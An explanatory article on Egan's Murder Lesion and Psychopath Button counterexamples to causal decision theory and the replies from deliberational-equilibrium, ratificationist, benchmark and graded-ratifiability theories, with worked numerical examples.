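# Egan's counterexamples to causal decision theory and the replies

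## The two theories, Death in Damascus and Egan's counterexamples

Causal decision theory is the view that you should do whatever you expect to cause the best results. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s to replace evidential decision theory, the view that you should do whatever you would be happiest to learn you had done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the causal view now prevails among people who distinguish the two. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) argued that the causal view is false. The *Philosophical Review* published the finished paper in 2007, and philosophers have argued over its two main cases ever since.

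The better known of these is the Psychopath Button, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Nearly everyone seems to think that he should not press it, but the obvious calculation in causal decision theory gives pressing the higher expected utility.

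### How the two theories score an act

Both theories score an act by averaging over dependency hypotheses, a notion Egan takes from the philosopher David Lewis. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do. It amounts to a long list of conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". You don't know which hypothesis is true, so you divide your credence (your degree of belief, between 0 and 1) among them.

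Write K for a dependency hypothesis and A for an act. Let c(K) be your credence in K, c(K|A) your credence in K on the supposition that you do A, and v(KA) the value to you of doing A when K is true. Then, summing over all the Ks:

Evidential value of A = Σ c(K|A) v(KA)

Causal expected utility of A = Σ c(K) v(KA)

The formulas differ only in the credence they use. The evidential formula treats doing A as evidence about which K is true, so each act has its own set of weights. The causal formula uses your current credences as the weights for every act.

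Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. You may take a closed box alone, or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice and has put $1 million in the closed box if the guess was that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever you choose, and count value in dollars. Taking one box then has an evidential value of 900,000, and taking both has an evidential value of 101,000. The causal formula uses your present credence p that the million is there for both options, because nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box. Taking one box has a causal value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has a causal value of 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is higher by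 $1,000 whatever p is.

The Smoking Lesion has the same structure in a medical setting. Susan would enjoy smoking. She knows that smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, but only because a certain condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100, and that the condition always causes cancer, which has no other cause. Suppose also that her credence that she has the condition is 0.4 if she smokes and 0.1 if she does not. The evidential value of smoking is then 10 − 40 = −30, against −10 for abstaining, so an evidential decision theorist abstains. On the causal formula, with q for her present credence in the condition, smoking has value 10 − 100q and abstaining −100q, so she should smoke.

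Most causal decision theorists think that is the right answer and regard abstaining as a kind of superstition. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, wrote that the noncausal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich and others disagree and defend taking one box, mainly because people who do so end up richer. Egan, however, said that cases like Susan's had converted him to the causal theory, and he accepted its verdict about her.

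### Death in Damascus

The 1978 paper in which Allan Gibbard and William Harper made the causal theory public already contained the kind of problem Egan exploited. They used an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day and explains that he was surprised because their appointment had always been for Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that Somerset Maugham told a version in his play *Sheppey* (1933) and that others go back to the ninth century or earlier.

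Gibbard and Harper turned this into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. His choice of city does not affect the entry, but it is strong evidence of which city the entry names.

Suppose that the book is right nine times in ten, whichever city he chooses, and that survival has utility 1 and death 0. The causal expected utility of going to Aleppo is then his credence that the book names Damascus, and that of going to Damascus is his credence that the book names Aleppo. Suppose he initially thinks it 25 per cent likely that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Going to Aleppo therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 and going to Damascus 0.3, so he starts to lean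 towards Aleppo.

But he can see that he is leaning towards Aleppo. If he now thinks it 75 per cent likely that he will go, his credence that the book names Aleppo rises to 0.7, and the scores swap: Damascus 0.7, Aleppo 0.3. If he turned back towards Damascus in response, the same reasoning would make it likely that Death is waiting there, and Aleppo would look better again. The cities score the same only when he thinks he is exactly as likely to go as to stay. Becoming more confident that he will choose one city lowers that city's score. An evidential decision theorist avoids this swing because each city's evidential value stays at 0.1.

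This is decision instability, in which leaning towards any option makes another look better. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expected utility supposing you have decided on it. Richard Jeffrey, himself an evidential decision theorist, introduced the idea, and Paul Weirich and Harper gave it its causal form in the mid-1980s. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because someone who has decided to take both still expects to get $1,000 more than by taking one. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable. Letting a coin toss decide is ratifiable if Death cannot predict the toss, but Weirich ruled this out by imagining a Death who notices when someone randomises and comes for him wherever he is.

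The man's problem is uncomfortable, but it is not an obvious objection to the causal theory, because the two cities are alike and few people feel strongly that one is the rational choice. The options in Egan's cases are asymmetric, and most people who hear the cases have a firm view about what to do.

### The Murder Lesion and the Psychopath Button

In the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. If she shoots and hits him, things will go very well for her. If she shoots and misses, they will go very badly, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life and resents them. If she doesn't shoot, her life will go on tolerably. She has practised, her rifle is accurate, and she thinks it likely that if she were to shoot, she would hit. She also knows of a brain lesion that tends to make people attempt murder and to make their hands shake when they fire.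 Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

Egan values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and refraining at 0. On the credences he lays down only two constraints: Mary's credence that she would hit if she shot is above one half, and the same credence on the supposition that she does shoot is below one half. For sample figures take 0.6 and 0.1, and let her think it 20 per cent likely that she will shoot. Then:

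Causal expected utility of shooting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Evidential value of shooting = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

Refraining scores 0 on either formula. So a causal decision theorist in Mary's position shoots, and an evidential decision theorist does not.

Her credences are coherent. They require only that, on the supposition that she refrains, she is 72.5 per cent confident that a shot would have hit. But they do depend on her doubting that she will shoot. Egan remarks in a footnote to the draft that her credence in shooting has to be below one half. That is slightly too strict (with the sample figure of 0.1, anything under five ninths would do), but her doubt matters, and Egan wrote it into the published version, where Mary is fairly confident that she will not shoot. With the conditional credences held fixed, each extra 0.1 of credence that she will shoot lowers the causal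 score of shooting by 1.25, and once that credence passes 0.36, refraining scores higher.

Paul's case works the same way with higher stakes. Whether he is a psychopath settles what pressing would do to him, and pressing cannot turn him into one. Let pressing be worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, with refraining at 0. Let his credence that he is a psychopath be 0.05, rising to 0.95 on the supposition that he presses. Then:

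Causal expected utility of pressing = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

Evidential value of pressing = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5

These figures are consistent only if Paul thinks he is very unlikely to press, with a probability of at most 1 in 19. If his credence that he is a psychopath, conditional on refraining, is 0.01, then his credence that he will press is about 4 per cent. If that credence rose to 9 per cent, pressing would score below refraining.

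The table gives the causal expected utility of the risky act in each case, first using the agent's present credences and then supposing the agent has made a decision. Refraining always has an expected utility of 0.

| Risky act | On present credences | Having decided to do it | Having decided to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary shoots | 2 | −8 | 4.5 |
| Paul presses | 4.5 | −94.5 | 8.9 |

Neither Mary nor Paul has a ratifiable option. If Paul decides to press, he has excellent evidence that pressing will kill him, but if he firmly decides to refrain, he is almost sure that he is not a psychopath, and pressing then seems safe. This is why Brian Skyrms, in an appendix to the chapter by Harper (2022), *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, classes the Murder Lesion with Death in Damascus. It also means that Egan, who holds that Mary and Paul should refrain, favours an act that is not ratifiable.

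### The argument

Egan's case against the causal theory has the same form as the familiar case against the evidential one:

1. The correct theory of rational decision does not endorse irrational acts or irrational policies.
2. It is irrational for Mary to shoot, and it is irrational for Paul to press.
3. Causal decision theory endorses shooting and pressing, and more generally a policy of doing, in cases like these, what you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.
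4. So causal decision theory is not the correct theory of rational decision.

The second premise rests on the general principle that, when you face two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Egan adds that "worse" has to take account of the size of the payoffs as well as their probability, because an act that will probably turn out badly can still be worth doing if the unlikely good outcome is good enough.

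Whether the principle condemns shooting depends on how "expect" is read. On her initial credences, Mary does not expect shooting to cause the worse outcome, because she thinks she would probably hit. She expects a miss only on the supposition that she shoots. The principle therefore condemns shooting only if it applies to what she expects given that she shoots, and a causal decision theorist can ask why that should override what she believes now.

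Read this way, the principle still differs from evidential decision theory, as Susan's case shows. If Susan smokes, she gets bad news about her health, and her prospects are −30. But if she had abstained with the same body, they would have been −40. So even on the supposition that she smokes, she expects smoking to cause the better outcome, and the principle does not rule it out. If Paul presses, his prospects are −94.5, and if he had refrained, they would have been 0. His pressing is evidence of harm that pressing itself will cause, whereas Susan's smoking is evidence of harm she would suffer whether or not she smoked.

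Egan attributes both results to one feature of the causal formula, which is that it holds c(K) fixed across the options. This stops Susan from treating a mere symptom as a reason, which was the theory's original appeal. It also stops Paul from considering what pressing would reveal about its effects. The theory's slogan is to do what you expect will bring about the best results, and Egan thinks that holding your initial causal beliefs fixed is a poor way to follow it when the act itself bears on those beliefs.

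A variant in the published paper shows that a small change turns the counterexample to evidential decision theory into a counterexample to causal decision theory. The lesion still causes people to smoke, but instead of causing cancer directly it makes their lungs vulnerable, so that smoking gives cancer to those who have the lesion and to nobody else. The statistics can stay much the same, but Susan's smoking is now evidence that smoking will harm her. Harper points out that Gibbard described nearly the same case in 1992, though Gibbard was asking whether it makes sense to commit yourself to a randomised choice.

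Egan extends his diagnosis to cases involving time travel and oracles. A time traveller who knows that the library of Alexandria burned should smuggle a document out before the fire rather than try to prevent it, however well equipped she is. If a trustworthy oracle tells someone to expect a bite from a rabid dog, that person should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes rather than poison the neighbours' dogs. These cases are starker than Mary's or Paul's, but we have to accept more to entertain them, and Egan uses them mainly to clarify what goes wrong in the other two.

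The argument depends mainly on the second premise, and the evidence for that is informal, consisting of Egan's own reaction and those of the people he consulted. Some of them had no clear sense that it would be irrational for Mary to shoot, but nearly everyone seemed to find it irrational for Paul to press. The difference may arise because, in the sample figures, Paul risks his life for a moderate gain, while Mary's good and bad outcomes are equally far from the status quo. Egan believed that both cases succeed but pointed out that he needs only one. Harper worries that anyone with scruples about killing will find it hard to put themselves in Mary's or Paul's place, and that their reluctance to shoot or press may be partly moral even when the question is only about rationality. The decision theorist James Joyce later rewrote the Murder Lesion with a despot as the target, which makes Mary's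 preferences easier to share.

Egan offered no replacement for causal decision theory, writing in the draft, "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place". He had been inclined to make ratifiability a condition on rational choice, until a three-option case from Anil Gupta changed his mind. The most direct repair would be to score each act with the causal beliefs you expect to hold once you have done it. But replacing c(K) with c(K|A) in the causal formula gives the evidential formula, on which Paul should not press the button but Susan should give up smoking. In *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* (2022), Melissa Fusco points out that Gibbard and Harper had proved the same result in their 1978 paper for their own version of causal decision theory, on standard assumptions about conditionals.

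## The defence that causal decision theory gives the right answer after full deliberation

A defender of causal decision theory can accept its formula and object that Egan applies it too early. Shooting scores well for Mary on the credences she holds before she has considered what she will do. Once she notices that she favours shooting, she has new evidence about whether she has the lesion. Joyce (2011) develops this defence in detail in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. He argues that the theory gets Egan's cases exactly right, and that Egan misapplies it by making Mary commit before she has taken in all the available information about what shooting would cause.

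### Joyce's Murder Lesion

Joyce assigns numbers to the case. One person in five has the lesion. Eighty per cent of the people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. Ten per cent of the people without it shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10 to Mary, a miss −30, and refraining 0. If she starts from the population figures, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, and shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.

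Two rules govern what Mary should do with that number. Under Current Evaluation, she should always rate her acts by their causal expected utility, using her credences at the time. Under Full Information, she should act on those ratings only if her credences already take in all the freely available evidence that is relevant to what her acts would cause. So 2 is the correct initial rating for shooting, but she should not act on it yet.

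Joyce draws a comparison with a blackjack player who can look at the dealer's face-down card for free. Her estimate of her chances may be correct for someone who hasn't seen the card, but she would be foolish to bet on that estimate without looking.

Mary's free evidence is about herself. On the population figures, she is 24 per cent confident that she will shoot (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). She has just found that shooting scores higher than refraining, and she thinks she does what scores higher, so 24 per cent is now too low. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, compared with one in 19 of those who refrain. As she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she has to become more confident that she would miss.

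Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about the Psychopath Button in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. If pressing is rational and you know you are rational, then you know you will press, so you can't also be confident that you are not a psychopath. On this view, you can have the credences Egan stipulates only if you doubt your own rationality or can't tell which way your deliberation is going.

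### Deliberating to an equilibrium

To work out where this process ends, Joyce uses a model of deliberation that Skyrms developed in the 1980s. You start with a credence that you will perform each act, and you calculate each act's causal expected utility. You then compare each act with the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by your credences in the acts. You raise your credence in acts that beat the status quo, though not all the way to certainty, and adjust your credences about the world to match. Then you calculate again. You stop at a deliberational equilibrium, where the newly calculated utilities give you no reason to change your credences.

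If p is Mary's credence that she has the lesion, the score of shooting is 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p. Refraining always scores 0. While p is below 0.25, shooting looks better and she becomes more confident that she will shoot, which raises p. Above 0.25, refraining looks better and p falls. At 0.25 the acts tie, and she has no reason to become more or less confident that she will shoot.

How confident she then is that she will shoot depends on how she revises her credences along the way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that her credence in the lesion stays at 2/3 conditional on shooting and at 1/19 conditional on refraining. Then the acts tie when her credence in shooting has risen from 0.24 to about 0.32:

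| Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | Causal expected utility of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.9 |

In a two-option case like this, someone who revises continuously will settle at the tie. If they revise in large steps, they may overshoot and swing back and forth for a while, though Armendt notes that the swings die out if the steps shrink suitably over time. With more than two options, a stable equilibrium is not guaranteed.

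The model also doesn't explain why, when you discover that an act looks best, the epistemically rational response is to become slightly more confident that you will do it. Schwarz raises this question in *Back to ratificationism?* and adds that when a problem has several equilibria of unequal value, the model can lead you to a poor one simply because of where you started. Neither worry matters much in Mary's case, because it has only one equilibrium and Joyce needs to claim only that Mary can't rationally settle anywhere else.

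### Why regret does not settle the matter

Because the acts tie, Joyce concludes that Mary may do either. She will regret whichever she chooses. If she decides to shoot, her credence in the lesion rises to 2/3 and the score of shooting falls to −16.7. If she decides to refrain, that credence drops to 1/19 and shooting scores 7.9.

Joyce therefore rejects both Egan's claim that causal decision theory tells Mary to shoot and his claim that shooting would be irrational. Joyce's defence does not yield the verdict most people give, that she should refrain.

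Two principles could both be called "no regrets". One forbids acting on a rating when you know that free evidence, available before you have to act, would overturn it. Joyce accepts this principle, which follows from Full Information and rules out shooting on the basis of the initial score of 2. He rejects the other, which forbids any choice that you know you will regret once you have made it. The evidence behind Mary's regret comes from the choice itself, so she can't consult it beforehand. And since she would regret either act, the principle doesn't help her choose between them.

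Arntzenius (2007) had proposed a similar theory a few years earlier in *No Regrets*, but he gives regret much more weight. He takes from Edith Piaf's song the maxim that rational people never make decisions they can already tell they will regret. He supports one version of it by comparing your later self to a friend who shares your values and knows more than you do, whose advice you would surely take. He also uses this version against evidential decision theory. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem knows that, whatever the boxes contain, she would wish she had taken both if she saw inside them.

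Arntzenius has no strong intuition that pressing the psychopath button is wrong, but he is troubled that a causal decision theorist immediately regrets either decision. He therefore requires a rational person to be in deliberational equilibrium. In his version of the case, the credence that you are a psychopath is 0.9 if you press and 0 if you don't, with Paul's payoffs of 10 and −100. In equilibrium you are 1/11 confident that you are a psychopath and 10/99, or about 10 per cent, confident that you will press. The figures he prints, 9/110 and 10/110, contain a slip. If there are several equilibria, an ideally rational person is in the one with the highest utility.

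To make this a theory of decision, Arntzenius borrows from game theory the idea of a mixed decision, which is a decision to perform certain acts with certain probabilities. He tentatively identifies it with having those probabilities, at the end of rational deliberation, as your credences about what you will do. The resulting theory, which he calls "odd, to say the least", evaluates these credences but not the acts themselves. Arif Ahmed objects that you can hardly be 90 per cent confident of refraining while you are indifferent between refraining and pressing, unless you have given up your agency. Schwarz replies that indifference and confidence often go together. A donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can settle on one and be sure it will eat that one without thinking it better.

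### Acting before equilibrium

Armendt thinks that the causal theory needs neither Arntzenius's requirement nor Joyce's. He holds that it rates your options at every moment of deliberation, and that each rating is right for the credences you have then. It favours shooting at the start, but favours refraining once Mary realises that she is set to shoot and probably has the lesion. Egan's mistake is to criticise the theory for its initial advice when Mary makes her decision later, with different credences.

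Armendt also argues that people think Mary should refrain because they stop after one step of deliberation, from "shooting looks best" to "so I probably have the lesion". But if Mary takes one more step and sees herself as someone who refrains, she has reason to think that she would hit if she shot after all. Nothing in the case requires deliberation to end when refraining looks better.

Armendt agrees that the options tie if deliberation reaches equilibrium. But deliberation may also end earlier, because you are tired or have other things to do, and then you should do whatever looks best at that point. He agrees with Joyce that foreseen regret does not rule out acting. For practical purposes, he recommends just picking an option when you can see that you are in a case of this kind, a short cut that suits all three accounts. The short cut is useful because equilibrium credences are hard to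 work out once the payoffs and correlations are uneven.

Armendt's disagreement with Joyce arises when Mary has to act at once. Armendt says that she should shoot, because shooting is better given what she believes at that moment. Joyce can agree if further thought would put her at a disadvantage, since Full Information covers only freely available evidence. Mary's evidence at that moment does favour a hit, and she has no time to learn otherwise, though someone who shares Egan's intuition will still see this as the same bad advice.

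Two other defences depend on what a decision theory is supposed to evaluate. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan condemns shooting under one description of Mary's situation, while causal decision theory recommends it under another that is inconsistent with the first. He grants that the theory can recommend unratifiable acts, but treats it as a theory of rational decision making, not of rational acts. He also argues that some agents can get themselves to do the best act only if they revise their credences by imaging, which moves the credence in each excluded possibility to the nearest remaining ones. Adam Bales (2020), in *Intentions and Instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if the options in a decision are intentions, not outward acts. His defence therefore depends on that view of options, which is disputed.

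### When the correlation is nearly perfect

Joyce's verdict is easiest to accept when the lesion is a modest risk, but he holds that the options still tie when the correlations are as strong as 0.999. They tie when Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.25, and that value depends only on the payoffs, not on the strength of the correlation. If her credence in the lesion is 0.999 conditional on shooting and 0.001 conditional on refraining, she settles at a credence in shooting of just under 0.25. By then she has already taken the correlation into account, and she still thinks the odds are three to one that a shot would hit, which, given her payoffs, makes shooting exactly as good as refraining.

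A critic will find Mary's belief about what a shot would cause hard to accept, because she is also practically certain that if she does shoot, she will miss. Both beliefs are correct on her evidence. Nearly all her credence goes to two possibilities, that she has the lesion and shoots or that she lacks it and refrains, so she is almost sure that she will do the wrong thing. The dispute is over which belief should guide her. Joyce says it should be her current belief about what a shot would cause, not what she would believe after choosing to fire.

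Joyce also gives a reason to distrust the intuition that Mary should refrain. It may come from framing and loss aversion, since the case presents refraining as a neutral baseline and a miss as a heavy loss, and people tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Mary's utilities are supposed to include how much she minds missing, so any extra weight would count it twice. Armendt is not convinced that loss aversion is the source, because Egan stresses what Mary comes to expect rather than how much she dreads it. A case without any losses would better test whether loss aversion explains the intuition.

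### Pruss's two boxes

Pruss (2025) gives an example in *More decision theory stuff* and in a comment below that post. You may take one of two boxes. A nearly perfect predictor has predicted which one you will take and filled both accordingly. Box A holds $60 if the prediction was B and $10 otherwise. Box B holds $50 if the prediction was A and $0 otherwise.

Let q be your credence that the prediction was A. Then:

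Causal expected utility of A = 10q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 50q

Causal expected utility of B = 50q

When q is 0.6, each box is worth $30. Neither choice is ratifiable. If you settle on A, you expect to find $10 and to have passed up $50, and if you settle on B, you expect to find nothing and to have passed up $60. Joyce's theory lets you take either, yet A seems clearly better. Pruss argues that if A held $50 or $0, just as B does, you should be indifferent, and that the actual box A holds $10 more than that whatever the prediction was.

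Ahmed had already used a comparison between decision problems to argue that causal theorists can't avoid endorsing pressing the psychopath button. The argument adds a second button that also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and gives no evidence about whether you are one. Pressing this second button is better than doing nothing. In a choice between the two buttons, Egan's is better by the causal theory's standard, because it does the same thing without the fee. So, Ahmed argues, pressing Egan's button must be better than doing nothing.

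Schwarz answers that the value of pressing a button depends on what else you could do, because your alternatives affect what you should expect yourself to do. He sets the payoffs for pressing Egan's button at −90 if you are a psychopath and 10 if you are not, and treats pressing it as conclusive evidence that you are a psychopath. When the only alternative is the button with the fee, you expect to press Egan's button and conclude that you are a psychopath, so you give pressing it a value of −90. When the alternative is to do nothing, you end up 10 per cent confident that you will press Egan's button, and pressing it has a value of 0. Comparing the values across the two problems works only if your credences are the same in both, but they should differ.

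A defender can say the same to Pruss. With $50 or $0 in each box, you settle at even credences, and each box has an expected value of $25. Adding $10 to A makes you more inclined to take it, which makes it more likely that the predictor expected this and left only the $10 there. If someone added the $10 after the prediction, and the predictor hadn't foreseen it, the bonus would give you a reason to take A without being evidence about the prediction, and causal decision theory would tell you to take A.

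That explains how the tie persists despite the extra $10, but it does not make B look any more sensible. Every payoff in the puzzle is a gain or nothing, and neither box is a status quo, so loss aversion can't easily account for the preference for A. The defender can at least point out that taking A is permitted. The remaining dispute is whether someone who takes B has made a mistake. Joyce has to say no. Pruss's own proposal, which he later recognised as David Barnett's graded ratifiability, implies that they have, though he remains dissatisfied with it.

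### Mixed decisions and unstable indecision

*A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) raises a different objection, to Arntzenius's promise of decisions without regret. In its example, a game-show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicts you will not open. You also get $10 for opening box A, wherever the $100 is. The two options are equally good, at $55 each, when you are 11/20 confident that you will open A. Arntzenius averages the values of the two acts, so he also values the mixed decision with those probabilities at $55.

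But if the host can foresee which box you will finally open, however you come to open it, you are sure to miss the $100. The mixed decision is worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50, so as soon as you have made it you would rather take either box outright. Plommer proves that every mixed decision is unratifiable in any Egan case where your credences about the world, given the act you end up doing, don't depend on how you came to do it. With the illustrative figures for Joyce's Murder Lesion, a mixed decision to shoot with probability 0.32 is worth about −5.4, while shooting and refraining are each worth 0.

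Arntzenius could reply that his mixed decisions are states of credence, not further options that you might prefer or regret. Plommer accepts that this saves the theory as an account of what you should believe about your acts, but the reply gives up the aim of avoiding regret. This matters less for Joyce, who never asked for a choice without regret, and Plommer tentatively sides with him about the credences. Plommer corrects Joyce only on mixed acts, which Joyce had counted as permissible along with the other acts.

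Plommer does raise a practical difficulty for Joyce. Suppose Paul reaches equilibrium and picks pressing. As his hand moves towards the button, he becomes more confident that he will press it, and refraining looks better again. He must either somehow keep his equilibrium credences until it is too late to stop, or go through with an act that he now thinks is worse. Armendt's account suggests that, if the act is over quickly, Paul's choice was right given the credences he had when he made it. But if he still has time to stop, the account implies that he should stop, which returns him to deliberation.

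Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* shows that indecision can be unstable too. Suppose that Death always foresees where an undecided traveller will end up but predicts straightforward decisions correctly 60 per cent of the time. Staying undecided means certain death, while deciding on a city gives the traveller a 40 per cent chance of survival. Yet whichever city he decides on, he would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving in the other. He therefore has no ratifiable act and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz considers several responses, including that every choice is irrational and that decision theory gives no answer in this case. He is not sure which response is right.

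One commenter on Schwarz's post replies that indecision is not something you choose, so a defender should not rate it as an option. Schwarz agrees that it is not a further option, but thinks that any theory which recommends indecision must deal with cases that penalise it. He imagines that Death's sister strikes down anyone who ends deliberation unsure of what they will do. This is a serious problem for Arntzenius, who requires that state. Joyce and Armendt can treat the penalty as a reason against further deliberation. The traveller then has no duty to continue to equilibrium, and they can tell the traveller to pick a city and go.

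## Theories that refrain in Egan's cases and still take both boxes

None of the defences so far gives Paul a decisive reason not to press the button. Some philosophers are sure that he has one, and equally sure that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory supports only the first verdict and causal decision theory only the second, so these philosophers have tried to build a theory that supports both.

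### Ratificationism

The simplest proposal is to choose only ratifiable acts, those that still look best supposing you have decided on them. In Newcomb's problem this rule selects taking both boxes. But in Paul's case neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable, so he is irrational under this rule whatever he does. Wedgwood (2013), in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, allows that Death in Damascus may be a dilemma with no rational option, but he thinks the rational choice for Paul is to refrain.

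Egan considered a repair called lexical ratificationism, which ranks every ratifiable act above every unratifiable one and ranks the acts within each group by evidential value. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so it still ranks first. Paul has no ratifiable act, so he compares the evidential values, −94.5 for pressing the button and 0 for refraining, and refrains.

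Egan gave up on this repair because of Gupta's Three-Option Smoking Lesion. You can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. Most cigar smokers have a medical condition that would make cigarettes better for them and abstaining much worse. Most cigarette smokers have a condition that would make cigars better for them and, again, abstaining much worse. Most people who abstain have neither condition and are best off abstaining. Sample values might be:

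| | Cigar smokers' condition | Cigarette smokers' condition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke cigars | 50 | 60 | 5 |
| Smoke cigarettes | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose your choice is almost conclusive evidence of which column you are in. If you settle on cigars, you expect that cigarettes would have been better, and if you settle on cigarettes, you expect that cigars would have been better, so neither is ratifiable. Abstaining is ratifiable, so lexical ratificationism requires it. But if you are torn between cigars and cigarettes, you seem to know at least that you shouldn't abstain. Egan concluded that no form of ratificationism can handle such cases.

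*Problems for Decision Theories*, a 2008 blog post, defends the ratificationist answer. The evidence in Gupta's case is your final decision, not your first inclination. If ratificationism persuades you to abstain, that is strong evidence that you have neither condition, and if you have neither, abstaining is best for you. Egan replied that a decision theory should also let us criticise other people's choices, and that it would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that they should have abstained when abstaining would probably have harmed them. The post answers that we can't advise other people in these cases until we see what they decide, which is a large concession. Johan Gustafsson instead revised ratificationism. He argues that his version gives the expected verdicts in the Smoking Lesion, the Psychopath Button and Gupta's case.

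### Scoring acts against a benchmark

Wedgwood drops ratifiability and changes what an act's score measures. In his Benchmark Theory, you first divide the possibilities into states that you can't affect, such as dependency hypotheses. With two options, the benchmark for a state, b(K), is the average of what the two are worth in that state. An act's comparative value in the state is the amount by which it beats or misses the benchmark. You then average these comparative values, using your credence in each state conditional on the act:

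Benchmark score of A = Σ c(K|A) [v(KA) − b(K)]

If Paul is a psychopath, pressing is worth −100 and refraining 0, so the benchmark is −50. Pressing falls 50 short of it and refraining beats it by 50. If he is not a psychopath, the benchmark is 5, and pressing beats it by 5 while refraining falls 5 short. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 supposing he presses and 0.01 supposing he refrains, so:

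Pressing = 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 5 = −47.25

Refraining = 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.45

Paul should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes beats the benchmark by $500 and taking one box falls $500 short, whether or not the million is there, because the million raises the benchmark by as much as it raises the payoffs. The scores are therefore +500 and −500 whatever the agent's credences.

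The title of Wedgwood's paper alludes to Tolkien's Gandalf, who tells Frodo that they don't choose the times they live in and need only decide what to do with them. Wedgwood similarly thinks that you can't choose the state of the world, so all that matters is how your options compare within each state. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers find a million is instead comparing payoffs in different states.

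Wedgwood's argument for conditional credences draws on an analogy with belief. Your evidence may make it very probable that it is raining and you don't believe that it is raining. But you shouldn't believe this conjunction, because it would be false if you did. Whether you should believe a claim depends on how probable it is on the supposition that you believe it, and he thinks choice works the same way.

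The theory has contentious results even with two options. In one of Wedgwood's examples, a predictor who is practically never wrong has filled two boxes, of which you may take one. If she predicted Left, she put $100 in Left and $120 in Right. If she predicted Right, she put $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right. Left scores −10 and Right scores −250, so under the theory you should take Left, although people who take Right leave with five times as much. Wedgwood regards taking Right as managing the news, but reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagree.

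### Comparing options in pairs

With two options, an act's benchmark score is half the amount by which it beats the other act, supposing you choose it. Barnett's graded ratifiability starts from this comparison and makes ratifiability a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. On this view, you should prefer the act that beats its rival by more, or loses to it by less, if you choose it. Pressing loses to refraining by 94.5 supposing Paul presses, while refraining loses to pressing by only 8.9 supposing he refrains. Paul will regret either choice, but he will regret refraining far less. Joyce would reply that once Paul is in equilibrium, he has already taken this evidence into account and has no further reason to favour the smaller regret.

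Barnett doesn't turn this into a full theory of what you ought to do, because cases with three or more options cause problems, as Podgorski (2022) explains in *Tournament Decision Theory*. The problems are easiest to see when Wedgwood's benchmark is extended to the average of all the options. Suppose that in Death in Damascus you love Aleppo and would much rather die there, and that Death's predictions are practically certain. In Podgorski's version, you can also go to Babylon, where Death's brother will torture and kill you. If Death expects you in Aleppo, their sister will catch you on the road to Babylon and bring you back to Death. If Death expects you in Babylon, he leaves you to his brother and waits in Aleppo.

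| | Death expects you in Aleppo | In Damascus | In Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |

Without Babylon, the benchmark is 550 in each of the first two columns. Aleppo scores −450 and Damascus −550, so you should go to Aleppo, as most people would expect. With Babylon as a third option, the benchmarks for those columns fall to 400 and 200. Aleppo then scores −300, Damascus −200 and Babylon −700, so you should go to Damascus. Adding Babylon reverses the ranking of the other two cities, even though Babylon is worse than Damascus wherever Death expects you and never better than Aleppo.

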